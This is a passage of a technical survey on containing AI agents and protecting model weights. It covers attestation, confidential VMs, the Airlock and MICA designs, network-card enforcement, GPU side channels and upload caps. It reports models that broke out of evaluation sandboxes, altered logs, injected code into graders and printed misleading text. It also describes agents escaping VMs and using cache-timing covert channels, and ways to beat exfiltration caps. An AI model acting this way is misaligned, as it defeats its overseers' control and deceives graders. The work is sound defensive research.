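Train delivers the token but cannot change it without invalidating the signature, so Store can rely on the token without trusting Train. The random number shows that the token is fresh. Without that number, an attacker could save a token from a clean run and present it again after replacing the software.

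A malicious host could still pass on Train's genuine token and keep the key that Store sends back. To prevent this, Train creates its own encryption key and has the key's hash included in the token. Store then encrypts its reply so that only the owner of that encryption key can read it. Abdollahi and colleagues use a similar link in Airlock, where the token includes hashes of the guest's certificate and of an identifier for the current boot.

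Whether a guest's report can be trusted depends heavily on the list of approved values. Every update to Train's kernel changes its hash, so somebody has to maintain the list. If an old kernel with a known flaw stays on it, an attacker can start that kernel and obtain a valid token.

The software that starts guests could also use attestation when assigning labels, refusing to attach the `weights` type to any guest whose measurements are not on the approved list. IBM's design for sHype moved toward this by including a virtual security chip for each guest alongside the label rules. A measurement would not show that a label is too broad.

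### What a confidential virtual machine hides

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor protects the guest's memory and registers from the hypervisor. AMD's version encrypts each guest's memory with a separate key. Arm's also checks every memory access against a table that the hypervisor cannot change. This helps a developer who wants to run Train on a rented computer without trusting the cloud provider.

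The drawback is that ordinary introspection stops working. Google Cloud's scanner, for example, does not support confidential virtual machines. The guest still runs a complete operating system with network services, so an attacker can break into it in all the usual ways. Qu and colleagues describe the case of a rootkit that steals model weights from a confidential guest while the hardware protects the rootkit from inspection. The host can still enforce placement rules, because it chooses where the guest runs and which devices it gets. But the host's owner has to rely on signed evidence about the state of the software inside the guest.

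Two research systems restore some ability to inspect a guest. *00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) uses a feature of AMD processors that creates several privilege levels within one guest. Its monitor runs at the highest level and the guest's operating system at a lower one, so even a compromised kernel cannot alter the monitor. The guest's owner connects to the monitor over an encrypted channel. However, the host carries this traffic and could warn a rootkit that an inspection is coming. The paper's threat model excludes such collusion.

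RealmEye deals with collusion by letting the Arm firmware choose when to scan, so the host cannot tell a scan from an ordinary resumption of the guest. But the same firmware guards every confidential guest on the computer, and RealmEye makes it interpret data that a hostile kernel may have written. A flaw in the code that interprets this data could put all the guests at risk, a drawback that Qu and colleagues do not consider.

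Whether the protection is worth the lost visibility depends on whom the operator distrusts. It may well be worth it for Train on a rented host. For Agent-1 on the developer's own hosts, the protection would mainly hide the agent from the people who want to watch it, unless they have another source of records, such as Airlock's second guest.

Signed evidence is also only as trustworthy as the hardware and firmware behind it. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported in April 2026 that a flaw in AMD's firmware, which Google had already fixed on its systems, could have let a malicious hypervisor write into confidential guests' memory by misdirecting the IOMMU. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, attacks the same type of guest through a part of AMD's Zen processors that tracks the stack, where a program keeps its temporary data. Both flaws undermine the guarantee that a host cannot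 tamper with a guest after it is measured.

### A valid token and an honest agent

Attestation and memory protection do not establish whether the measured software is still uncompromised or whether the agent is honest, as Abdollahi and colleagues state for Airlock.

Suppose Agent-1's guest starts from an approved image, and the agent later uses a kernel flaw to take it over. A token requested after the takeover has a new random number and a valid signature, but the same starting measurement. Arm's tokens also include measurements that software adds while the guest runs, which would help if the attack loaded a new program and something measured it. An exploit that only changes the kernel's memory adds no such measurement. Introspection may find traces of the takeover, but a scan that finds nothing shows only that the monitor did not recognise an attack at that moment.

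It is even harder to establish that a guest is honest. A hash can confirm which model weights a server loaded, but not how the model will behave. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's evaluations in 2026 began in sandboxes that OpenAI had set up, so a signed measurement of each sandbox at the start would have been accurate but given no warning of the breakouts.

OpenAI's report on that incident gives operators reason to rely on the logs that graders and monitors see, because none of the attempts that OpenAI observed to manipulate the record of the models' tool use changed those logs. Some models had cheated to get answers and tried to hide this from the evaluator by erasing or altering their outputs or message logs. They abused the feature that condenses a long conversation into a summary, put malicious code into the evaluator's container, and printed text meant to mislead. The models were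 trying to deceive the automated graders, and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

This supports keeping records where the agent cannot reach them, but OpenAI is describing its own systems, and only the attempts it found. The models wrote openly about their deceptions in their reasoning, which made them easier to find, and a model that did not might have escaped notice. An intact log can also contain false statements. If an agent prints text meant to fool a grader, the log preserves that text exactly, and a grader that accepts it will still give the wrong score. Operators should therefore grade an agent on effects they can check from outside, such as whether an exploit works when they rerun it on a clean machine, and not on the agent's description of what it did.

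| Question about a guest | Who or what can answer it | What could make the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which memory and devices can it reach? | The hypervisor, or the firmware for some confidential guests | A flaw in the hypervisor, firmware or hardware |
| What may it share? | The hypervisor, from the guest's label | A label that is wrong or too broad |
| Where did its traffic go? | A broker on the host | A path around the broker, or a destination that forwards data |
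| Which programs is it running? | A monitor that reads its memory from outside | Altered kernel records, or a program that ran between scans |
| Which software did it start with? | A verifier that checks a fresh, signed token | A stolen signing key, a flaw in the platform or an outdated list of approved values |
| Is that software still uncompromised? | Nobody with certainty, though a monitor can find known signs of tampering | An attack that the monitor does not recognise |
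| Which tools did the agent call? | A log kept outside the guest | Calls that bypass the logged interface, or actions inside a script that the log records as one command |
| Why did the agent call a tool? | Nobody directly, though the model's written reasoning is evidence | Reasoning that omits or misstates the purpose |

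## Placing the enforcer beyond the reach of both agent and host

An ordinary hypervisor keeps its labels and second-level page tables in the host's memory, and brokers such as Tracekit Box's proxy run as programs on the host. An agent that breaks out of its guest and takes over the host can therefore rewrite the policy, read the real keys and edit the log. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports three escapes from an ordinary QEMU virtual machine by one OpenAI model. OpenAI now plans for a compromised host. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, some of its tests in October 2026 started with an agent already in full control of its host, to find out whether it could still reach the internet.

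To stay out of the host's reach, an enforcer can run in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read, or on a separate processor on the network card.

### Airlock: one guest for the agent, another for the enforcer

Airlock, a research design that Abdollahi and colleagues published in November 2026, runs the agent in one confidential virtual machine (the *workload guest*) and the software that enforces the rules in another (the *Airlock guest*). The workload guest has no usable disk or network card of its own, so all its files and connections come through the Airlock guest.

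The design uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, in which the host's hypervisor still supplies memory and schedules guests. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) controls the second-level page tables of confidential guests. Only the RMM can write to those tables, so an agent that takes over the host cannot map a confidential guest's private memory.

The two guests connect in four steps:

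1. The host sets aside memory and starts both guests. The RMM hashes the initial contents of each.
2. Each guest gives the RMM a policy that names the other guest by its hash.
3. The RMM compares those hashes with its own measurements. It also checks that the two policies agree on which region of memory the guests will share, and that both forbid the workload guest to share memory with the host.
4. The RMM maps the shared region into these two guests only, removes any memory that the workload guest was sharing with the host, and blocks new sharing.

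From then on, neither the guests nor the host can change the policy. The agent cannot start before then, because the workload guest's files and the command that launches the agent arrive through the shared region.

This is mandatory access control with hashes in place of labels. Hashes rule out the mistake of giving a guest the wrong label, but the operator has to write new policies after every kernel update. The policy is also fixed, whereas an administrator could change sHype's policy while guests ran. In Airlock, only the connection between the guests is fixed. The operator can still change the list of sites that the agent may contact, because that list is in the Airlock guest.

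Guests that share memory also need to signal each other. Normally the host carries these signals, so a hijacked host could forge them, or the workload could use their timing to send the host a coded message. In Airlock, a guest requests a signal to its partner through the RMM, which sends it only if both policies allow it. If the partner is running on another processor core, the RMM interrupts that core immediately. Otherwise the signal waits until the host next runs the partner. The RMM hides the signal's contents and handling from the host and rejects forged signals. With current Arm interrupt controllers, the host can still detect that a signal is on its way, but a newer version, GICv5, should prevent this.

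### How it checks files and connections

If Agent-1 has taken over its guest's kernel and asks for a file outside its project, the request goes to a program in the Airlock guest that serves files from a single directory and does not follow links out of it. Before the program answers, a policy engine looks for a rule granting read or write access to that path or a directory above it. Airlock checks access when the agent opens the file, while Tracekit Box checks an agent's changes only when they leave the guest.

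The rules apply to particular users, and the workload's kernel reports which user is making a request. An agent that controls the kernel can therefore claim to be any user. A hijacked workload is limited only by the widest access the rules give any of its users, including the administrator account, so that account's rules need to be narrow too.

OpenShell's supervisor handles web requests inside the Airlock guest, where the workload can't reach its checks or the real keys. It opens connections from that guest's own network card. The Airlock guest accepts no connections from the workload; it opens the channel between them itself and treats everything that comes back as an untrusted request.

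### A log that outlasts the enforcer

The Airlock guest has to process hostile requests, so an agent might find a flaw and break into it as well. That would compromise the guest's rules and keys, but Airlock is designed to preserve the log entries written before the break-in.

A program in the Airlock guest records each policy it loads, each decision on a file and each outgoing connection. Every record includes the hash of the one before, so altering or removing a record breaks the chain. By default, the program sends a batch of records every two seconds to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It also sends a record every ten seconds when nothing is happening, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a stopped log.

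Nobody can take back a connection once it has left the machine, so a new HTTPS connection opens only after the ledger confirms its record. File accesses, unencrypted web requests and name lookups do not wait for confirmation, so an attacker who takes over the Airlock guest could erase the last few seconds of their records. Each ledger entry holds only 8 KiB, and in busy periods some records do not fit. If the attacker deletes the local copies of those records, the ledger shows that they existed but not what they contained.

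### What still has to be trusted

Abdollahi and colleagues treat the agent, its kernel and the whole host as hostile. Their guarantees depend on:

- the processor
- the firmware, which consists of the RMM and a more privileged monitor that switches between the host and the protected guests
- everything in the Airlock guest, including its Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy engines and the log program
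- the people who choose the policies, and the verifier that checks the guests' measurements
- the external ledger, for the log only.

*More Granular, Less Trust* (2026), which presents a finer isolation scheme for Arm processors, puts the RMM at 33,000 lines of code and the more privileged monitor at 500,000. The operating system in a confidential guest has at least 26 million lines. The rule that the workload may communicate only with the Airlock guest depends on the firmware, so this part of mandatory access control has moved from the hypervisor into much smaller code. The rules on files and websites depend on a complete Linux system in the Airlock guest, so they have not moved into smaller code.

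An agent that takes over the host can still stop both guests. If the host has its own network connection, the agent can use it, and Airlock then guarantees only that the agent does not get the user's credentials. Airlock makes the takeover harder, though, because the host no longer runs the programs that serve the workload's files and connections. Those programs are an obvious target for an escape.

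### What the prototype measured

No commercial chip supported Arm's confidential guests when Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock, so they used QEMU's emulation to check that it worked and a low-cost development board to measure its speed. The timings are approximate because the board's processor lacks the protection hardware and software imitates it.

| Measurement | Comparison system | Airlock |
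|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two guests | 38.5 microseconds | 9.9 microseconds |
| Message and reply, 64 bytes | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| Message and reply, 256 KB | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Local work per agent task | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |
| Total time per agent task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds, or 95.0 with the log |

The first row compares Airlock's signals with signals that the host carries. The other rows compare Airlock with the same software running in a single confidential guest. Signals are faster in Airlock because they skip the host, but large transfers are slower. Socket throughput fell by 51 to 70%. Throughput fell by at most 14% for most file operations, but by 35% when every small write was forced onto the disk before the next one started.

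For the last two rows, an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol ran 12 tasks six times on each system. Airlock increased the mean time per task by 7%, and the log added another 4%. Most of the time added by the log came from connections, since a task opened 14.6 on average and each waited about a quarter of a second for the ledger.

The 7% slowdown is small mainly because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model; local work took a third longer. The total is also noisy. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps. The workload guest had two virtual processors while the comparison system had three, which may explain some of the slowdown. A training job that moves large checkpoints and does not wait for a remote model would probably slow down more.

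The evaluation did not check whether the agent's answers were correct. It also included no attack by a capable agent, so the argument for Airlock's security is based on its design.

### What Airlock leaves open

Abdollahi and colleagues name NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as processors that could run Airlock, so the lack of hardware may be temporary, though other limits would remain on any chip.

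Airlock does not close timing channels. Tom's Hardware reports that in OpenAI's October tests, agents in separate microVMs exchanged secrets by timing the processor's cache. OpenAI had asked them to try, and in most of its tests of hidden channels it had pointed them to the channel or supplied a protocol. Keeping such agents on different hosts still requires placement rules. A workload can also pass data to a hijacked host it colludes with by encoding the data in the values it writes to the few device registers the host still emulates.

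The design also does not cover physical attacks or denial of service. By itself, it does not stop the host from replacing the disk with an older copy. When Abdollahi and colleagues added a file system that detects this, large reads slowed from 112 to 14 megabytes per second. They attribute the slowdown to the board's lack of encryption hardware and expect a much smaller one on production chips.

For agents, the most important limit is that they can misuse services they are allowed to use. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, point out that an agent can act outside its job even when every request it sends carries valid credentials. They built a checkpoint that filters the data agents receive from their tools. Even so, in four answers the agent gave an exact protected value that it had never received but had reconstructed from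 other data. In a separate trial, an agent learned about hidden data from the number of rows its queries returned. Airlock would treat all these requests as ordinary traffic to a permitted database.

Checking the contents of each request can help. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, which compares the files, addresses and arguments in an agent's tool calls with a policy. Omega blocked all the attacks in its test set, in some cases by asking the user to confirm, and a check took about 40 milliseconds. But somebody still has to foresee the misuse and write a rule against it.

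### MICA: firmware rules for a chain of guests

Airlock takes its fixed policies from MICA, a firmware extension designed for chains of guests that do not trust each other (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Sharing is caring*).

A MICA policy sets separate read and write permissions for each guest that shares a region, so data can flow in one direction only. In one demonstration, a gateway guest receives a video and passes it to an encoder. The encoder passes it to a third guest, which screens it for nudity and returns the result to the gateway. An attacker who controls the encoder can watch the video but can send it only to the screening guest.

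To limit where data can go next, a policy states whether each partner may share memory with the host, and whether it may have connections the policy does not list. The RMM tests reachability by following every direct or indirect connection a new guest would have and checking the policies along the way. In the example cluster, Store could let Train read the weights but not overwrite them, and could refuse to connect if Train had any channel to the host.

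The checks run during set-up and add 2 to 4% to a guest's start-up time, plus about 1.5 seconds to load a policy. A signed report covering the whole group takes 246 milliseconds for two guests and 598 for three. After set-up, guests exchange data without the RMM's involvement, and messages arrive 2.5 to 14.5 times faster than if the guests encrypted them and sent them through the host's memory.

However, all the guests in a group must run on the same host. An operator who follows the conflict set {weights, agent} can use MICA between Store and Train, or between an agent and Mirror, but not for a connection between hosts. MICA also leaves timing channels open, so it cannot replace the conflict set.

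### Privilege levels inside the agent's guest

AMD and Intel already sell processors that support confidential guests, and both companies' processors can run an enforcer inside the agent's own guest. On AMD processors, the enforcer can use the same privilege levels that protect 00SEVen's monitor from a compromised kernel. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), there are four levels, and software at level 0 decides which pages of memory the others may read, write or execute. *Hecate*, a research system from 2022, used these levels to add a firewall and check the kernel for tampering. *PS-UIE* (2026) uses them to check the integrity of the programs that a guest runs.

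Each virtual processor runs at one level at a time. According to *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), the guest can request a level switch from the hypervisor. A hijacked host can therefore delay the enforcer but not alter it. Intel's equivalent, partitioning, runs up to three smaller guests inside a confidential guest, beneath a trusted enforcer.

Al Sadi and colleagues object that such an enforcer controls only its own guest. If several companies' guests form a chain, every company has to install the same enforcer and trust its code. Al Sadi and colleagues also worry that an agent may notice its restrictions and work against them. The first objection is stronger, because an agent under Airlock also gets refusals and can infer from them that it is restricted.

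Airlock would be hard to port to these processors because it changes the firmware, which would require help from AMD or Intel. Abdollahi and colleagues expect porting to AMD's design to be harder and suggest using its privilege levels instead.

### Enforcement on the network card

Some network cards already in use, such as Amazon's Nitro and NVIDIA's BlueField, have their own processor and memory and run software that the host cannot change. *SADRA* (2026), which presents an access-control system for such cards, notes that they meet two requirements of a reference monitor: they check every remote request, and an untrusted host cannot tamper with the check.

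*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes Sentry, security software for NVIDIA's BlueField-4 card, which sits on the machine's only path to the AI model. A proxy on the card decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules. Another program reads the memory of the container or microVM that the agent runs in, so it has to deal with the semantic gap. Sentry also uses AI models to classify the agent's messages. NVIDIA states that Sentry can cut off an agent within milliseconds, but gives no results from an attack. Sentry has so many functions that, like Tracekit Box, it will be hard to analyse in full. It also requires supported hardware (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, 2026).

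A card like this covers the gap that Airlock leaves on the host's own network, because even if Agent-1 takes over the host, its packets still have to pass through the card. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) stresses that network rules work only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces them, so a second network port that bypasses the card would defeat its protection.

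The card cannot control what happens inside the machine, such as Agent-1 reading another guest's disk image. Once the agent controls the host, it may also be able to send packets that appear to come from another guest, and then the card can enforce only the combined permissions of all the guests on that host. This is another reason for placement rules. If the host runs only agents, none of those permissions should give access to the weights.

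| Where the enforcer runs | What an agent gains by taking over the host | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On the host | The policy, keys and log | One escape defeats it |
| In a second confidential guest (Airlock) | Power to stop the guests, and the host's own network connection | Not yet tested on commercial chips |
| At the top level of the agent's guest (AMD, Intel) | Power to stop the guest, and the host's own network connection | Controls only that guest |
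| On the network card | Unprotected guests and files on that host, and possibly the combined network permissions of its guests | Cannot control what stays inside the machine |

A network card complements a protected enforcer because the enforcer keeps the keys and detailed rules away from a hijacked host, while the card limits where that host can send data. Abdollahi and colleagues also suggest moving the Airlock guest's work onto the card. The workload would then have to verify the card's software through attestation, and its connection to the card would need protection from the host.

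## Accelerators and the protection of model weights

AI models train and run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that models need. Most are graphics processors (GPUs). An accelerator keeps a working copy of the weights in its own memory, so anyone who controls the accelerator can read them. But the hypervisor has little control over what an accelerator does, because checking each operation would slow the accelerator down too much.

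*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives an idea of how much checking each command could slow a GPU workload. Its test program, which imitates a language model producing text, sent the GPU about 181 commands per step. Each step took 2.6 milliseconds, or about 15 microseconds per command. When a security feature added about 12 microseconds to each command, steps took 2.4 times as long. Packing the whole step into one command cut the slowdown to 4%, but a hypervisor checking that command would have to interpret all 181 operations inside it.

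### Giving a guest a whole accelerator

Operators therefore usually choose device passthrough, which gives a guest direct use of the accelerator. The hypervisor maps the accelerator's control registers into the guest's memory, and the guest's driver writes commands there without causing a trap. The IOMMU lets the accelerator access only the host memory assigned to that guest.

The hypervisor still decides which guest gets the accelerator, and it can check labels when it does. For example, it could assign an accelerator with the type `weights` to Train but not to Agent-1. It can also take the accelerator back. While a guest has the accelerator, the hypervisor cannot distinguish a training step from a program that copies the weights out of the accelerator, because the guest's driver and the accelerator's firmware control what happens on the chip.

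Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had to contain an AI agent that takes over machines and copies itself to them in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. In one test, they used passthrough to attach GPUs directly to some of the agent's target guests. Each GPU was alone in its IOMMU group, the smallest set of devices that an IOMMU can reliably isolate, but they still describe passthrough as a weaker boundary. Passthrough was also one reason they could not use a minimal virtual machine monitor and had to expose QEMU's larger set of emulated devices to the agent.

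In their main experiments, Guan and colleagues used a proxy instead of passthrough. Agents sent questions through the proxy to a shared pool of 30 GPUs, and it returned only the model's text. This arrangement suits most agents, which need a model's answers but not their own accelerator.

### Dividing one accelerator among guests

A device with *virtual functions* presents itself to the computer as several smaller devices. The hypervisor attaches one to each guest and gives each its own IOMMU table, so it controls which host memory each guest's share of the device can reach. The hypervisor does not control the accelerator's own memory, where the device's firmware keeps the guests apart. For NVIDIA's virtual GPUs, a manager program on the host helps the firmware do this and becomes part of the trusted computing base. MITRE's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-24200* describes a memory error in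 this manager that might let an attacker read data or run code. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) forbids virtual functions in its design so that the hypervisor can monitor every request.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides the chip into partitions, each with its own processing units and share of the memory. The operator's software chooses who gets each partition, and the chip enforces the boundary. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that partitions on NVIDIA's GH200 still share a set of counters. These counters record how often the GPU reads each page of the host's memory, and after 256 reads the driver moves that page into the GPU's faster memory. There are only enough counters for about 360 to 380 pages, after which the chip reuses old ones and loses their counts.

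In one experiment, a program read a page 254 times, then paused while a program in another partition read several hundred other pages. The first program then read its page two more times, but the page often did not move because its counter was gone. The researchers used this effect to build a covert channel that carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. They also used a separate leak in the driver to estimate the length of text that a language model in another partition was processing, with an average error of about five tokens (short pieces of text).

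Sending a terabyte of weights at that speed would take about 30 years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds. NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse and because untrusted customers do not share the link. The researchers replied that the attack does not require a shared link.

The partitions in this test belonged to containers that shared a driver, because NVIDIA does not support virtual GPUs on the GH200's Arm processor. Putting each partition in its own guest would separate the drivers, but the partitions would still share the counters. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also cite another attack, MIGraine, that worked between partitions set up as separate virtual GPUs. In the example cluster, the conflict set {weights, agent} prevents such leaks from Train to an agent by keeping them on different hosts, so they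 cannot share an accelerator.

### Fast links between accelerators

Large models need many accelerators that exchange data constantly. NVIDIA's GPUs within a machine do this over NVLink, which bypasses both the processor and the IOMMU. *NVBleed* (2025) tested two guests on one machine in Google's cloud. One guest could read a traffic counter on its own GPU and recognise from it which 3D character the other was drawing. A hypervisor can prevent this by giving one guest all the GPUs that share NVLink connections.

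*Remote direct memory access* (RDMA) lets a network card read or write another computer's memory without involving the processor at either end. Some systems extend this to GPU memory. The hypervisor assigns the card to a guest, and the IOMMU limits which host memory the card can reach. The cards and network switches determine which machines may exchange data.

An attacker who has taken over Train could therefore send weights to any machine on the fast network, bypassing the broker that checks Train's ordinary traffic. To prevent this, the operator has to enforce the label rules in the network too. The operator can either give the hosts that handle weights their own fast network or check each remote request on a programmable network card, as SADRA does.

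### Data left in memory

When a hypervisor takes an accelerator from Train and gives it to Agent-1, any weights left in its memory go with it. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) found that overwriting GPU memory takes time proportional to its size, and suggested building the overwriting into the hardware. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that even a GPU's small working areas, typically 16 to 64 kilobytes per processing unit, could expose a language model's answers to another program. Some makers had no complete fix, so programmers would have had to make every GPU program clear its own working area. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found that in NVIDIA's newer confidential mode, described below, a security engine on the GPU clears the memory, though outsiders cannot inspect parts of NVIDIA's software.

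Copies also remain in the host's main memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) put marked text into prompts for a language model that ran partly on a GPU, then searched the host's main memory. The search found nine of the sixteen marked strings after the first request and all sixteen after two more. After the server program ended, it found none in the memory regions it examined. sHype's placement rule assumes erasure between guests, which therefore has to cover the accelerator as well as the host's memory.

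A model server with many users can't restart between requests, so one user's data can leak into another's replies. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, demonstrated this on vLLM, a popular serving program. They used a known flaw to make vLLM reuse the first user's stored data for everyone, and it replied "Hello, Alice!" to a user who had introduced himself as Bob.

Their remedy, GIFT, extends labels into the GPU's memory. A small monitor, 5,600 lines long, runs in its own virtual machine and has sole use of the GPU, while the serving program runs in another. A request then goes through four steps:

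1. The user encrypts the prompt with a personal key, so the serving program handles only encrypted text.
2. The monitor decrypts the prompt, copies it to the GPU and records which user owns that part of the memory.
3. Before each GPU program runs, the monitor consults rules worked out in advance for how that program moves data. It updates the ownership records and blocks any operation that would mix two users' data.
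4. It encrypts the result with the owner's key before returning it to the serving program.

GIFT cut throughput by at most 5%. A version that also protects against an untrusted host cut it by up to 7%, or 10.7% when a small model drafted the large model's answers. GIFT does not address side channels.

### Memory faults

Rapidly rereading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate this on a GPU, flipping eight bits on a workstation card with error correction off. *GPUBreach* (2026) then used such bit flips to alter a GPU's page tables and read a language model's weights from GPU memory.

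NVIDIA recommended error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, as the main defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) reported that it uses 6.25% of memory and reduces speed by up to 10%, and showed that an attacker can overcome it. With correction off, they produced 72,000 to 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards. With correction on, the one card they could test had about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each uncorrectable error makes the GPU unusable until somebody resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. They also used the errors to gain full control of the operating system. NVIDIA has since updated its guidance, according to an August notice from OSG (2026).

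Lin and colleagues found no flipped bits in the GPUs they tested that had high-bandwidth memory, the kind of memory used in large AI accelerators. Stronger error correction would help on the other GPUs, but it would use more memory and slow them down.

These attacks started from an ordinary program on a computer whose operating system ran the GPU driver. With passthrough, the driver runs inside the guest, so the same attack should give control of only the guest's kernel if the IOMMU is on. The IOMMU does not protect the GPU's own memory, though, so guests that share a GPU could leak data to each other.

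### Confidential accelerators

A confidential accelerator extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to the chip that does most of the computation. In the system Asad and Grunseid tested, an Intel processor protects the guest's memory from the host, and the hardware and drivers encrypt traffic between the guest and its eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The GPUs also encrypt what they send each other. The processor and the GPUs sign reports about their state, and the guest can use the GPUs only after those reports pass a check.

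Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, assumed this system was secure and measured only its speed. They found almost no slowdown in computation itself. The delays came from commands, copies between the processor and the GPUs, and encrypted traffic between GPUs.

Older measurements look much worse. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues repeatedly swapped models in and out of one H100, a previous-generation GPU, so encrypted copying dominated the results. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) measured training on four GPUs that had to encrypt and check many small messages.

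| Workload | Cost of confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, one B200, tuned software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, one B200, standard software | 35 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, eight B200s, tuned software | About 3%, or 14% for short answers | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, eight B200s | 10 to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
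| Swapping models, one H100 | 31 to 41% less throughput | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| Training, four GPUs | 8.7 times as long per step on average | *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* |

The GPT-2-XL model had the worst slowdown in the last study, taking 41.6 times as long. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced that to about three times. Encryption built into the links between newer GPUs probably accounts for part of the improvement since then.

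Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across many machines, which is how developers train their largest models. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a network card and a GPU, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. A coming standard, TDISP, would bring the card and the GPU into the protected guest and allow direct transfers again, but the hardware and drivers were not yet available for Asad and Grunseid's system. For now, confidential accelerators are a practical way to run a finished model, but their overhead for the largest training jobs is unknown.

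### Protecting weights that are in use

Suppose Agent-1 needs answers from the finished model. The operator adds a guest called Serve to run the model and gives it the label {weights, answers}. Another guest, Gateway, has the label {answers, ask} and carries questions and replies. The operator also adds the type ask to Agent-1's label. Agent-1 can now reach Gateway, and Gateway can reach Serve, but neither Agent-1 nor Gateway can connect to Store.

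Store keeps the weights encrypted, so they can't be read from a stolen disk without the key. It releases the key to Serve after an attestation check like the earlier one for Train, except that this check also covers the accelerators. Serve then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. Its only network connection is to Gateway.

The gateway should accept only replies in an expected format. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends a one-in, one-out rule, under which a message may leave the server only if it answers an incoming request. A hijacked server could then send nothing unprompted and would need an accomplice to keep sending it requests.

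A path from the weights to Agent-1 remains, and the reachability test would report it. The operator cannot remove the path, because a model's answers depend on its weights. An attacker who takes over Serve after it has received the key could encode the weights in replies that look normal. Labels cannot prevent this because they don't limit how much data flows.

### Capping outgoing data

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) points out that weights are far larger than most secrets, which should make them easier to protect. Unlike a password, a terabyte of weights does not fit in a message. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever the method. A cap on outgoing data therefore works even if the data is encrypted or disguised, and the component that enforces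 it can be simple because it only has to count bytes.

The component that limits the transfer rate must be outside the guest, and preferably outside the host. *SNAS* (2026) describes a software rate limiter for sandboxes. A small program outside the sandbox gives each packet an earliest departure time, based on the packet's size and the permitted rate, and the kernel holds the packet until then. An agent that took over that kernel could remove the limit. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore calls for a physical limit on the connection out of the protected zone that holds the weights. It recommends keeping systems that exchange large amounts of data with the model inside that zone, so that their traffic does not count toward the limit.

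If a thief takes a fraction *f* of weights that occupy *S* bytes, compresses them by a factor *c* and sends them at *B* bytes per second, the theft takes

*t* = *fS* / (*cB*)

For a whole model of 1 terabyte, sent uncompressed at 1 megabyte per second, this is 10¹² / 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions:

| Theft of a 1-terabyte model under a cap of 1 megabyte per second | Time |
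|---|---|
| All the weights, uncompressed, using the whole cap | 11.6 days |
| All the weights, compressed 16 times | 17 hours |
| One tenth of the weights, uncompressed | 28 hours |
| One tenth of the weights, compressed 16 times | 1.7 hours |
| All the weights, uncompressed, using 1% of the cap | 3.2 years |
| All the weights, compressed 16 times, using 1% of the cap | 72 days |
| All the weights, uncompressed, through 100 machines with a separate cap each | 2.8 hours |

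Brown and Mazeika found in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that a thief could compress a model up to 16 times with little loss. Ordinary compressed models have to run quickly, but a thief can use a method that is slow to unpack. An operator should therefore base the cap on the compressed size. For theft of this model to take a year, the cap would have to be about 2 kilobytes per second, rather than the 32 calculated from the uncompressed size.

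The value of a partial copy of the weights depends on what the thief already has. A random tenth of an unfamiliar model may be nearly useless, but a thief who has an earlier version might need only the changes, which could be much smaller than the whole model.

The last row of the table shows why the cap must apply to the total. Separate limits on each machine add up, so an attacker who controls many machines can send a different part of the weights from each. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also suggests limiting transfers between machines inside the data centre, which would make it harder to collect the weights at one exit.

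### When answers are as large as the weights

A cap works best if legitimate traffic is much smaller than the model. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabyte per second is enough for 250,000 tokens per second. That may be plenty for a model used only inside a company, but a popular public service could need more. Over a month, the same cap lets out 2.6 terabytes, more than twice the size of the example model. In the online discussion of *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the proposal's supporters thought a developer's total output would probably be about as large as its best model's weights.

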